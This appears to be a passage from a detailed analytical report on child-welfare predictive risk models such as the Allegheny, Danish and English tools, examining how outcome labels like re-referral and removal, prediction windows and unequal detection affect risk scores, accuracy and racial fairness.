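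Evidence from Ontario suggests that unresolved need accounts for many returns. In *How Can Data Drive Policy and Practice in Child Welfare*, Fallon, Filippelli and colleagues (2017) analysed 15,695 cases that six agencies closed after an investigation in 2013/14. They classed a case as urgent if it involved sexual abuse, physical harm, or an investigation for neglect or physical abuse in a family with a child under four. They classed the rest, which mostly involved long-running family problems, as chronic. Within 12 months, 1,952 cases (12%) came back with a concern that investigators verified, and only 386 of these were urgent the second time. Much of this imbalance arose because chronic cases were three times as common to begin with. But even among the urgent cases that came back, 61% were chronic the second time. Fallon and colleagues warn that recurrence is not the same as re-victimization,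 because a worker can verify that a family needs a service without finding that anyone mistreated the child.

In a California study, *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact*, Palmer, Font and colleagues (2023) interpret further reports as a sign of continuing danger. They followed 43,419 children born in 2000 whose first investigation concerned neglect alone and who stayed with their families or returned to them. By age 18, a third had a later allegation of physical or sexual abuse, and these children made up more than half of all those reported again. They also checked whether the same people kept making the reports. Among children with a recorded source for both the first report and a later one, 94% had at least one further report from a different type of source, such as a teacher after a doctor.

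The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The source was on file for only 67% of the re-referred children, and a child with five reports from a parent and one from a teacher would still count as having a different source. First reports came from a wide range of people (police made 20% of them, and medical staff 16%), and re-referred children had a median of three further reports. Most of these children would therefore eventually have a report from a new source even if everyone was reacting to the same visible poverty. The later abuse allegations are better evidence of danger, though allegations can be wrong.

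### The first Allegheny tool

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate the more serious category of report, which made up 17% of its reports in 2015, so the score informs decisions only on the less serious category. Staff screened out 52% of the less serious reports between April 2010 and May 2016.

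Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) explains how the developers chose their labels. They wanted to predict the harm a child would suffer if the agency did nothing, but they had no data on children the agency had left alone, since staff had investigated about half of the past reports. Deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model because only 21 children had a report more than 50 days before such an event.

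The developers therefore chose outcomes that would indicate whether a screening decision was good. They trained one model on screened-out children to predict a further report, because a decision to screen out looks good if nobody reports the child again. They trained a second model on screened-in children to predict removal from home, because a decision to screen in looks justified if the family's problems turn out to be severe. Both models predict outcomes within two years. The developers chose this long window because screeners already concentrate on the current allegation, and a score for longer-term risk would add information missing from the caller's account.

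About half of all children had a further report within two years (53% of those staff screened out and 45% of those they screened in). Removal was much less common, at 5% and 13% respectively.

The developers had 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, each covering one child on one report. A family with three children and four reports could contribute 12 records, so frequently reported families carried more weight in training. The developers started with more than 800 candidate variables and dropped those with little statistical association with the outcome. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples and kept only the variables that remained strong predictors. The final re-referral model used 59 variables and the placement model used 71. Both were probit regressions, like the New Zealand benefit model.

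Each child received a score from 1 to 20 on each model, with each step covering 5% of children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of how screeners used the tool, confirms that screeners saw a single number for the whole report, the highest score of any child on either model. In the county's example, an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger child scores 7 and 11, so the screener would see 15.

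The screener could not tell from the highest score whether the tool was predicting a removal or another referral. A 15 on either model placed a child at about the same point in the ranking, but re-referral was far more common than removal and usually less serious. Taking the highest score also raised the numbers, so a 13 looked moderately high but was an ordinary result. The average maximum score per report was between 13.0 and 13.5 in every year from 2010 to 2016, compared with 10.5 for an average child on a 20-step scale.

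The placement score alone determined which reports fell into the top class, "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could override it. For all other reports, the higher of the two scores set the class as low, medium or high. The developers applied these classes to past reports, including those they had used to fit the models.

| Class | Share of reports | Further report within two years | Removal within two years |
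|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 2% |
| Medium | 28% | 42% | 4% |
| High | 27% | 55% | 9% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 47% | 22% |

The classes separated children much better on removal than on further reports. Children in the top class were 12 times as likely to be removed as those in the low class, but only 1.6 times as likely to have a further report. Even in the low class, three in ten children had a further report. The fall from 55% to 47% at the top is partly because only the placement score was used for that class. The agency's own actions may explain some of the rest, because it had investigated three quarters of these reports and taken some of the children into care.

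The re-referral model had an AUC of 72% on held-back records, compared with 76% for the placement model. Both figures are for the versions without race as an input, which the county put into use.

### Why the county dropped the re-referral model

The county used the two-model version until November 2018 and then replaced it with one that predicts only removal. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for the change. The main one is that further reports were less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect, the outcome the county cared about most.

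The county wrote that high scores "could reflect" custody disputes or other situations in which people call repeatedly about the same issue, but it did not publish a count of such cases. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023), in *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, use the model as an example of a badly chosen outcome and state as fact that it gave high scores to children in custody disputes. The problem is still plausible, because the number of recent reports about a family is the kind of input such a model relies on, and a bitter separation can produce many reports.

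The first call to the hotline was the most racially disproportionate step in the county's process, so a model predicting future calls tended to over-represent Black children. The model also ranked Black children less accurately, with an AUC of 67%, compared with 73% for other children.

Screening staff were less likely to see calls with high re-referral scores as suitable for investigation. But supervisors also overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins, which depended on the placement score alone, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Staff disagreement is therefore weak evidence against re-referral in particular, unless the county measured how much more often staff rejected re-referral scores than placement scores.

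The county also compared both sets of scores with children's hospital visits for injuries. The re-referral scores added nothing to what the placement scores showed. This is the most persuasive reason because it is the only one based on records from outside the child protection system. Further reports may still be related to injury, since the re-referral scores would also add nothing if the placement scores already contained the same information.

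The 2019 report also disclosed an error in how the model's accuracy had been measured. When the developers split their data into training and test sets, they made sure no child appeared in both, but they did not keep siblings together. Siblings on the same report have the same parents, so their entries for jail, benefits and earlier reports are nearly identical. They often have the same outcome too, because one new call can name every child in the home. If one sibling was in the training set and the other in the test set, the developers were partly testing the model on a household from its training data. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated the published AUC, but point out that the error did not affect how the tool performed in use.

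They do not give the size of the overstatement. It was probably modest for the regressions, which had only a few dozen weights and little capacity to memorize particular households. It may have been large for a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees. The developers tried one in early 2017 with about 730 variables, and its AUC for further reports was 87%, compared with 73% for the regression. They took this as a real gain and recommended adding a flag based on the random forest. For the second version, they kept all the children on a report in the same set and chose a form of regression with an AUC of 76% for removal.

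### How the window and the counting rules change the outcome

In the Allegheny data, 32% of children across all risk classes had a further report within one year and 44% within two. Extending the prediction window from one year to two would therefore change the outcome label from 0 to 1 for about one child in eight, even though the events in the children's lives would be the same.

In the California cohort, 64% of children first investigated for neglect had a further report by age 18. Among those who did, the median gap between the end of the first investigation or placement and the next report was 18 months. A model with an 18-month window would therefore have labelled about 32% of the children as 1 and given another 32%, who were reported later, the same 0 as children who were never reported again.

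The choice of event and the child's age at the first investigation matter as much as the window. The table gives the share of children in the California study who had each event before turning 18.

| Later event | All children | First investigated before age 1 | First investigated at ages 4–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any further report | 64% | 79% | 56% |
| Allegation of physical abuse | 26% | 37% | 20% |
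| Allegation of sexual abuse | 14% | 19% | 10% |
| Substantiated allegation | 29% | 47% | 17% |
| Removal from home | 16% | 34% | 7% |

About 80% of children first investigated as babies were reported again, so a model predicting "any further report" over a whole childhood would mainly have to identify the one in five who were not. The rate was almost the same whether the agency had first left the report unsubstantiated, substantiated it or placed the child in care.

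Published rates vary so much because studies differ in the window, event and population they use. Palmer and colleagues cite estimates of recurrence after a neglect investigation that range from 2% to 66%. US federal reviews have counted only a further substantiated or indicated incident within six months, and state rates by that measure ran from 1% to 12%. Ontario counts a new concern only if investigators verify it, and its follow-up period starts when the agency closes the case. In Allegheny the follow-up period starts with the first report, so a call made while an investigation is still open can count.

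Rates can also vary under a single definition. In Ontario, they ranged from 9% to 32% across agencies, and for cases closed after an investigation, the rate was higher in areas with more low-income households, lone parents and Aboriginal residents. Fallon and colleagues interpret this as a sign of hardship beyond what a child protection agency can fix. A model trained on the pooled data could pick up these area differences, as the New Zealand all-births model did through its office variable.

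Changes in the law can also affect the label. In late 2014 Pennsylvania broadened its definitions of maltreatment and of who must report it, and the number of reports rose. The developers of the Allegheny tool found that one version of the re-referral model had an AUC of 68% for children reported in early 2014, whose follow-up fell largely after the change, compared with 72% to 76% for earlier years. The placement model showed no such drop. However, the re-referral model without race, which the county used, had an AUC of 70% for 2014, only slightly below the 71% to 73% of other years. The test had fewer than 900 records for 2014, so it suggests a problem but cannot show how large it was.

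### Tests in four English authorities

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research centre in England, spent 18 months testing predictive models with four local authorities. Clayton, Sanders and three co-authors published the results in September 2020. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) describes how practitioners in each authority chose two outcomes to predict. In the table, a "plan" is a child protection plan and "care" means the child became looked after by the authority.

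| Starting point | Outcome | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Case closed with no further action | New contact, leading to a plan or care | New contact within 12 months |
| Case closed with no further action | Case open again, without a plan or care | Within 12 months |
| Early help completed | Referral to statutory services | Within 12 months |
| Contact with the authority (two models) | Plan or care | 6–12 months |
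| Referral | Plan, care, adoption, or a residence or guardianship order | 3 months to 2 years |
| Assessment | Plan | 1–12 months |
| Assessment | Care | 1–12 months |

Only the first three outcomes concern a child's return after a case or service has ended, and only the referral after early help closely resembles Allegheny's label. The first outcome is stricter, since the new contact must also lead to a plan or care. That requirement would exclude many repeated calls about a custody dispute, but it would also make the label depend partly on the authority's own decisions.

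Before it began, the team set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision. None of the 24 models reached it. Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome followed. To calculate average precision, an analyst ranks all cases by score, works out the precision at each case that had the outcome, and averages the results. Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that on average the models missed four out of five children at risk and were wrong in six out of ten cases they flagged. Adding text from social workers' reports helped some models and harmed others.

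The pass mark was hard to reach because the outcomes were rare. Seven of the eight occurred in 2% to 7% of cases, and the other in up to 17%. A model that scores cases at random has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, so it would get about 0.05 on a typical English outcome but about 0.53 on further reports in Allegheny, where 53% of the screened-out children had one. Even the hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model from the earlier explanation of AUC would fail, with an average precision of about 0.33.

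The English models were also better than chance in some respects. If an outcome affects one child in 20 and four in ten of the children a model flags go on to experience it, the model does about eight times as well as picking children at random. Ten of the 24 models had an AUC above 0.65, but the researchers dismissed this as an "easy win" that mostly reflected correct identification of children who were not at risk. The low rate of detection is the more serious failing for a social worker, because most of the children whose cases later escalated would have had reassuring scores.

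The tests are good evidence against using these particular models, but they provide little evidence about whether further reports are a worse label than removal. The authorities had between three and seven years of data, and more cases might have improved just over half of the models. Michael Sanders, one of the researchers, told Community Care that it was now up to anyone who believed such tools worked to publish how well they performed.

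### Re-notification in Australia

Australian agencies track repeated reports closely, but published models trained to predict a re-notification are hard to find. There would be plenty of data to train them. New South Wales receives more than 240,000 reports a year of children at risk of significant harm, an average of two per reported child, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *No capacity to allocate*.

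Any national model would have to reconcile different ways of counting notifications. Six of the eight states and territories used the child protection agency's definition to decide which calls to record as notifications, and the other two used the caller's, according to *Child protection Australia 2016–17* from AIHW, the national health and welfare statistics agency. Thresholds also affect the count within a single state. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* reports that South Australia recorded 608,725 notifications between 2018 and 2025 and that 42.5% of them met the threshold for a child protection concern, so a label that counted only those would exclude more than half of the notifications.

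Official measures of recurrence use other definitions. The New South Wales family and community services department (FACS NSW) counts children with a new report within 12 months of the agency closing their case plan for reasons such as achieving a goal. The national indicator in AIHW's *4.1 Child protection resubstantiations* covers only children with a substantiated finding, and counts a later notification only if it is made within 90 or 365 days and investigators also substantiate it. The first measure could therefore include a returning family that the second leaves out.

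The closest tool in use is Queensland's Family Risk Assessment, a points-based questionnaire that workers complete during an investigation. Jenkins and Tilbury, in *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment*, tested it on children the state investigated in 2018, using a further investigation within 12 months as the outcome. They found that the tool was racially biased and that practitioners' discretion did not correct the bias. A further investigation is a narrower outcome than a re-notification, because someone must make a new call and staff must decide to act on it.

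### The case for predicting further reports

This label is attractive in practice because it supplies many positive cases. When the Allegheny developers updated their data in 2017, they had 36,585 records of screened-out children. At a rate of 53%, about 19,400 of these would have had a further report. The 46,503 records of screened-in children would have contained only about 6,000 removals. With more positive cases, a developer can estimate more weights reliably and check accuracy within smaller groups of children.

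Unlike a substantiated finding, a further report is observable for children the agency never investigated. If staff wrongly screen out a report, a later call may be the first sign of the mistake. The absence of a later call is much weaker evidence that the decision was right. The Allegheny developers cautioned that a child can have no further contact with the agency and still not be safe.

Someone outside the agency usually decides whether to call, so the label depends less on an investigator's standard of proof. The agency still has some influence because it decides which calls to log, and its response can depend on how many there have been. The Queensland Government's *Decision making at intake* includes a flowchart that staff use to check whether there have been two or more intakes within 12 months. Allegheny staff visit a family before deciding on its fourth report in two years if nobody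 has investigated the earlier ones. One persistent caller can therefore raise a child's risk score and, separately, prompt the agency to look more closely.

The New Zealand newborn models offer some support for this label, since the one trained on notifications identified children with later findings about as well as the one trained on findings. But those models scored a whole birth cohort, whereas Allegheny had to rank families who had already been reported, among whom another report is common.

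FREOPP's *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* (2026), guidance from a US think tank, still lists repeat reports among the outcomes a state might predict, alongside future maltreatment and entry to foster care. It advises states to test several outcomes and to check each model against events it was not trained on, such as serious injuries and deaths. In Allegheny, the re-referral model added nothing on a check of that kind.

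## Removal from home as the predicted outcome

Allegheny County stopped predicting further reports in 2018, mainly because they were only weakly linked to serious abuse and neglect, but it continued to predict removal. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county's tool estimates the probability of safety problems so significant that a judge will order the child's removal within two years of the report. Because removal requires a court order, one angry relative cannot bring it about simply by making another report.

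Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, also chose removal from home for a Danish model, partly for practical reasons. Danish registers date each removal, but they record school absence by month and some illnesses by year, so a researcher often can't tell whether an absence or illness came before or after a report. Removals are also common enough to model. In the Danish data, a removal followed 3.6% of reports within four months, while only five children in the country died by homicide in 2019.

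Removed children also tend to have more serious problems than other reported children. Of the children Danish authorities removed in 2017, 22.5% had a recorded mental illness that year, compared with 11.9% of children who were reported but not removed and 1.5% of children who were not reported. Some of these illnesses may have contributed to the removal or resulted from it.

Other agencies also use removal as the predicted outcome. Douglas County, Colorado, has a tool much like Allegheny's, and *Better Together* (2025) describes a large field experiment in which teams could consult a removal risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding which reports to investigate.

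### What a removal records

Children enter care for reasons other than maltreatment. In *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, Gorham, Hardy and colleagues (2025) list a parent's imprisonment, substance abuse in the family, a child's own severe health or behavioural problems, and parents giving up custody voluntarily. Their model scored 31,518 Ohio children enrolled in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They counted a child as placed when the insurance record switched to a category for adoption, foster care and kinship care, or when the child's identity number indicated a custody episode. The model had an AUC of 78%, but its label does not distinguish children who were abused from children whose only parent went to prison.

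A child can also suffer severe abuse without being removed, for example if the abuser moves out or nobody discovers the abuse. As with a further report, the label depends both on harm and on whether people, here agency staff and judges, act on it. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* notes that a worker's opinion of risk may sometimes account for most of the variation in which children an agency removes. A judge can reject a weak case but does not see the families that the agency leaves alone.

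Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the Allegheny model, acknowledged "valid concerns" in 2019 that models like theirs might be predicting how the system responds instead of the underlying risk to the child. They compared the model's scores with hospital records to address these concerns.

### The second and third Allegheny versions

The developers of the second version had 82,211 records of children reported between April 2010 and July 2014, and followed the children until July 2016. They trained and tested the model on the 45,801 records in which staff had screened the child in. The tool also scores families whom staff would have screened out, using patterns from cases that looked worrying enough to investigate.

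The developers used 32,224 of these records for training and 13,577 for testing, with 451 candidate variables. They chose LASSO regression, a form of logistic regression that adds

λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

to the total that the algorithm minimizes, where each b is a weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces all the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. It left 126 variables here.

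The developers dropped public benefit records and most of the behavioural health fields because the county's current data no longer matched its older data. They added birth records and the allegation itself, which the first version had ignored even though screeners relied on it heavily. The developers thought this omission might have made the scores less credible to staff.

The AUC was 76.0% overall, 74.4% for Black children and 77.4% for other children. The confidence intervals for the two groups overlap slightly, but a gap this large would be unusual if the model ranked children equally well in both groups.

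Screeners still saw only the highest score on the report. If that score was 18 or higher and the report included a child aged 16 or younger, the default was to investigate, and a supervisor who overrode it had to give a written reason. The default applied to 24% of reports. The tool recommended screening out another 4%, in which every score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. It made no recommendation for the remaining 72%.

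By early 2023, the county had moved to a third version, which again included behavioural health diagnoses. The tool is still in use in 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives no version number on its current page about the tool, so the county presumably uses the third version or a later update. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years". In 2024, the county more accurately described the predicted outcome as a removal ordered by a judge, but the current page does not explain that the score comes from predicting a decision.

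### Choices built into the Allegheny tool

Gerchick and colleagues audited an updated form of the second version for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organization. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), they argue that the developers treated policy decisions as technical choices, and that nobody had debated those decisions publicly.

One such choice was to give each household the highest score among its children. In the auditors' example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the youngest child, but the oldest child's score makes the whole family "high risk". Under this rule, the tool would label 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk, and differences in household size did not explain the gap. The county had also measured accuracy child by child, although screeners saw one result per household.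 When the auditors measured accuracy by household, it was sometimes worse.

The auditors also questioned the county's aim of using as much information as possible. They retrained the model without juvenile probation records, and its AUC fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. It fell by the same amount when they instead removed the "ever-in" variables, which record, for example, whether someone in the household has ever been in the county jail. Parents can't change these entries. In the auditors' data, the jail variable applied to 65% of reports about Black households and 40% of reports about other households.

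Those inputs are hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, because they barely affect AUC, which the county chose as its main measure. But the AUC here measures how well the model predicts removal, so the test cannot show whether the records help to identify children in danger. Dropping the ever-in variables also did little to reduce the racial gap. Among reports with five or more children, the gap in recommended investigations fell from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points.

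The ACLU team asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by publication. The county had defended the tool earlier in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), where it agreed with two outside ethicists that, because the tool was more accurate than current decisions, not using it would raise significant ethical issues. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, similarly argues in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that workers should not have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

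Later, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* contrasted the perceived effects of these models with their measured ones, and the county reports that racial differences in outcomes narrowed after it introduced the tool. These replies address whether the tool improves screening overall, but not why a parent's old jail record should count when the model predicts almost as well without it.

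### The Danish Decision Support tool

Danish researchers first tried a broader label that included removal. The municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring tested the resulting tool, Decision Support, on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019. In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited the tool after obtaining its formula and some of its documentation through a freedom of information request.

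The developers labelled a child as maltreated if a placement, a severe new report or a preventive measure followed within 180 days of a report. A report counted as severe if it concerned physical or sexual abuse, substance abuse by a parent, or a crime by the child. A teenager reported for theft could therefore count as maltreated. Preventive measures under Danish law range from financial help to a place in a youth club, and the documentation does not show which ones the developers used.

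The model was a linear formula with nine inputs, beginning

raw score = 0.1175 + 0.0541 × (age − 9.63) / 4.83 + …

The developers centred every input on its average, so the first number is roughly the share of training cases with the label, or 12%. Age has the largest weight. The difference between a newborn and a 17-year-old adds 0.19 to the raw score, whereas a first report of substance abuse by a parent adds about 0.15.

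The developers then converted the raw score to a scale of 1 to 10. A 17-year-old with no reports would score 8, while a newborn with a report of parental substance abuse would score 6. In the pilot, a two-year-old with suspected neglect scored 1. The social worker had rated the risk at 9 and kept that rating. Another worker raised a rating from 4 to 8 after seeing a score of 10 for a 16-year-old who had reportedly committed a crime.

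The label probably explains much of this pattern. In Denmark, placements rise steeply with age, and teenagers are more likely than young children to commit a recorded crime. A model could predict these events correctly and still be poor at identifying children whom adults are mistreating.

Hansen and colleagues also object that the developers standardized the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which lets information leak between the two. They cite research in which similar leaks greatly inflated accuracy. But with about 120,000 reports, the averages in the two sets would have been nearly identical, so this error probably made little difference. The label and the weight on age are more serious problems.

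The developers declined requests for the code and the evaluation results. They had already begun a new version, but put further pilots on hold after legal experts questioned whether testing the tool on real cases was lawful. Ratner and Schrøder found that Danish organizations had cancelled, paused or significantly changed all four of the country's attempts to build such a tool, and that none had gone into full use.

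### The Danish removal model

Michael Rosholm, who led the Decision Support project, and three co-authors published the removal model a month after the audit. The article addresses several of the auditors' criticisms, though it is not a formal reply. The model predicts a single event, removal within four months, which is how long Danish authorities have to investigate. The team kept all children of the same mother in the same data set, and reported that its conclusions held when it adjusted the predictions for age.

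Rosholm and colleagues started with 195,639 reports about 102,309 children, made between April 2016 and December 2017. After excluding unborn children, young people over 17 and those with missing records, they had 173,044 reports. They trained four kinds of model on 70% of these and tested them on the rest. The best was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the earlier trees' errors. Its AUC was 87.3% with all the available data and 85.9% with only the information that caseworkers can legally see.

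About 18% of reports in the top tenth of risk scores were followed by removal within four months, compared with almost none in the bottom half. The model therefore ranked reports well, but more than four in five children in its highest-risk group stayed at home during that period.

| Model and group | Window | Share removed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, screened-in children | 2 years | 13% | 76% |
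| Denmark, all reports | 4 months | 3.4% | 87% |
| Denmark, no earlier agency contact | 4 months | 0.7% | 90% |
| Denmark, earlier agency contact | 4 months | 4.7% | 83% |

The AUCs of 76% for Allegheny and 87% for Denmark come from tests on different groups of children. Allegheny tested its model only on children whose reports staff had already selected for investigation, while the Danish test included every report. About 93% of the Danish removals involved children with earlier agency contact, and among children with such contact the AUC was 83%. The overall Danish figure is higher partly because known families are easy to separate from new ones. The difference between 76% and 87% therefore does not show that Danish records are better or that the Danish model is closer to measuring harm.

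### What a high AUC means when the outcome is a decision

When a model predicts removal from home, its AUC measures how closely removal decisions follow the case file. Suppose an agency removed every child with five or more earlier reports and no other child. A model that used the number of reports would predict those removals with an AUC of 100%, whether or not the rule identified children in danger. If workers then began to rely on what they saw during home visits and made better decisions, the AUC would fall even though more of the removals were justified.

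The Danish results suggest that removal decisions closely follow the case file. A LASSO model with only seven inputs had an AUC of about 82%. Two inputs counted recent reports, four described the agency's own recent services and removals, and the seventh was whether the child lived with at least one parent. Families with this history may well be the most dangerous, but they may also be the ones for whom workers have already tried the milder options, so that removal is the next administrative step.

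Rosholm and colleagues found that adding data caseworkers could not see, such as parents' income and criminal records, improved their model's AUC only slightly. They infer that caseworkers already have most of the information they need. But the model predicted caseworkers' decisions, and information caseworkers never saw would add little to that prediction even if it were highly relevant to the child's safety.

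Their test for missed cases has a similar weakness. They treated a case as an error if the agency did nothing for four months and then intervened during the next eight, which happened in 15.2% of the cases without an early intervention. This judges the agency's earlier decision by its later one, although something new may have happened in between. In the introduction, they say that more than 60% of these missed cases had a score of 9 or 10, but the article's table shows that share only for later removals. For all later interventions, the share was about 31%, compared with the 20% that random scoring would produce.

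Comparing scores with events outside child protection is more informative. Children who scored 9 or 10 had 5.9 times the odds of becoming a crime victim the following year of those who scored 1 or 2. The pattern was very similar among children for whom the agency had done nothing in the first four months, so removal cannot have caused all of it. Poverty could explain some of the association, and the researchers describe such links as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model predicts maltreatment.

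The problem becomes harder to detect once staff can see the scores. If a high score makes a worker more likely to remove a child, the removal counts as a correct prediction. Hansen and colleagues warn about this, as do Rosholm and colleagues, who add that a model could appear to improve each time its developers update it without necessarily detecting more maltreatment.

In a trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, giving supervisors the risk score increased foster care placements among the children at highest predicted risk (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). Those placements may have been justified. But suppose 35 of 100 high-scoring children would have entered care without the score, and the score led to five more removals. A model retrained on these records would predict a 40% risk of removal and be perfectly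 calibrated, although the children were in no more danger than before.

### A two-year score and an immediate decision

*AI Mismatches* (2025), which uses the Allegheny tool as a case study, distinguishes the model's inference from the worker's task. The model predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home within two years, while a hotline screener has to decide how much attention a case needs when the call comes in. The label is the same for a removal next week and one in 20 months.

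The Allegheny developers intended some of this difference when they chose the long window. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes the tool as help for cases where the call leaves the immediate or long-term risk unclear. That is a reasonable purpose, but screeners need to know which of the two risks they are looking at. Interviews summarized in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that Allegheny screeners had received little information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable, and had made a game of working out how it behaved. The screeners interviewed also knew that its predictions did not match what they were trying to decide.

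Danish caseworkers raised the same issue during the Decision Support pilot. According to Hansen and colleagues, the caseworkers first ask whether the child is safe now, and then what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help. The two questions involve different risk factors, so caseworkers cannot use a single score to answer both.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County in which workers made decisions about 207 reports. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years, but were told to look at it only after an initial discussion. The model used 460 variables about earlier child protection contact and public benefits, but nothing from the current report.

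Workers readily accepted scores that matched their own view. They found scores in the middle of the scale unhelpful, and one worker called them "useless". The screen also showed the removal rate for each score, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Nobody in the transcripts discussed these percentages.

When a score surprised them, workers usually explained it by the family's history. In one case, a mother had injured her child during an altercation. A worker said the team would investigate regardless of the score, and guessed that without the family's earlier records the score "would be a 1". In another, the team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns. Workers also pointed out that the tool could not account for a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. They were right that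 the model did not use the current report, but some wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and decisions to investigate. The sample was small, and the estimate is compatible with each extra point raising the odds of an investigation by about 6%, which would add up to a substantial difference across the scale. The workers also knew researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

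The score changed the team's decision in only two cases. In one, workers had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse. A score of 16 led them to reconsider because they could not rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, they had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed investigating the two reports together.

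## Unequal detection and its effect on risk scores

Detection bias affects substantiated findings, further reports and removals. Families under closer observation have more entries in the agency's files for the same amount of harm, and a model trained on those files will give them higher scores. The effect is easy to calculate for hypothetical families, but researchers have argued for decades about whether real groups with more records are in more danger or under closer observation.

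### Equal harm, unequal records

The formula for further reports applies to any recorded outcome. In shorter notation, the recorded rate of maltreatment in a group of children is

r = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true prevalence (the share of children who suffer harm), d is the chance that the agency records a finding for a harmed child, and f is the chance that it records one for an unharmed child. The detection chance, d, covers every step between the harm and the entry in the file, including how readily the local office substantiates reports.

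Suppose 10% of the children in Group A and 10% of those in Group B suffer harm, but detection and false findings are both twice as likely in Group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmed | 100 | 100 |
| Harmed, with a finding | 40 (40%) | 20 (20%) |
| Unharmed, with a finding | 18 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| All findings | 58 | 29 |
| Recorded rate | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| Share of findings that are correct | 69% | 69% |
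| Harmed, with no finding | 60 | 80 |

A model calibrated to these records would score Group A as twice as risky as Group B. If the agency suspected bias, it might ask experts to re-examine every finding. Even if the experts made no mistakes, they would confirm 69% of the findings in each group and might conclude that the agency treats both groups alike. They would miss the problem because they would not look at the harmed children who have no finding, 60 in Group A and 80 in Group B.

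The audit would establish that p × d is 4% in Group A and 2% in Group B, but it could not separate p from d. Group B would have the same 29 findings, 20 of them correct, if only 5% of its children suffered harm, the detection rate was 40% as in Group A, and the false-finding rate was about 0.95%. The model would then be correct in assigning Group B half the risk. Only a measure of harm among children without findings could show which explanation is true.

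### Which errors change the ranking

The kind of damage label errors do depends on what they vary with. Random error, such as a typing mistake, is equally likely to flip any child's label. Class-dependent error varies only with whether the child suffered harm, so d and f differ from each other but are the same for every family. Covariate-dependent error also varies with other facts about the family, such as where it lives or how often it sees a social worker. This last type is the most relevant sense of label bias here.

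If the error is class-dependent, the recorded risk for a child with characteristics x is

f + (d − f) × P(H | x)

where H is harm. As long as d is greater than f, a child in more danger also has a higher recorded risk, so a model with enough data would still rank children correctly. Its percentages would be wrong, however. With Group A's error rates, a true risk of 50% would appear as 21%.

The published AUC would also be too low. If a is the share of recorded cases without harm and b is the share of unrecorded cases with harm, then

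AUC against records = 50% + (AUC against harm − 50%) × (1 − a − b).

In Group A, a is 31% and b is 6%, so a model with an AUC of 80% measured against actual harm would appear to have an AUC of 69%.

Covariate-dependent error can change how a model ranks children. A child in Group B with a true risk of 15% has a recorded risk of 3.9%, while a child in Group A with a true risk of 10% has a recorded risk of 5.8%. More data of the same kind would make the model's estimates more precise but leave the two children in the wrong order. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022), a paper on choosing training data, cites work on criminal justice by Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell, who found that even small biases in labels could make a tool perform differently across racial groups. A model could therefore look fair when tested on rearrests and still be unfair in predicting new offences. The 2022 paper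 lists child maltreatment hotlines among the settings where the same problem may arise.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, treat the gap between a target and its recorded proxy as measurement error. They distinguish this from errors that arise because a past decision determined which outcomes could be observed, or changed the outcomes. A child protection label can contain all of these errors, so correcting for unequal detection would not necessarily make it a good measure of harm.

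### Variables that measure contact with services

In the two-group example, a variable that records only a child's group would have an AUC of 59% against the records, because two thirds of the findings are in Group A. Its AUC against harm would be exactly 50%, but a developer who could see only the records would keep the variable.

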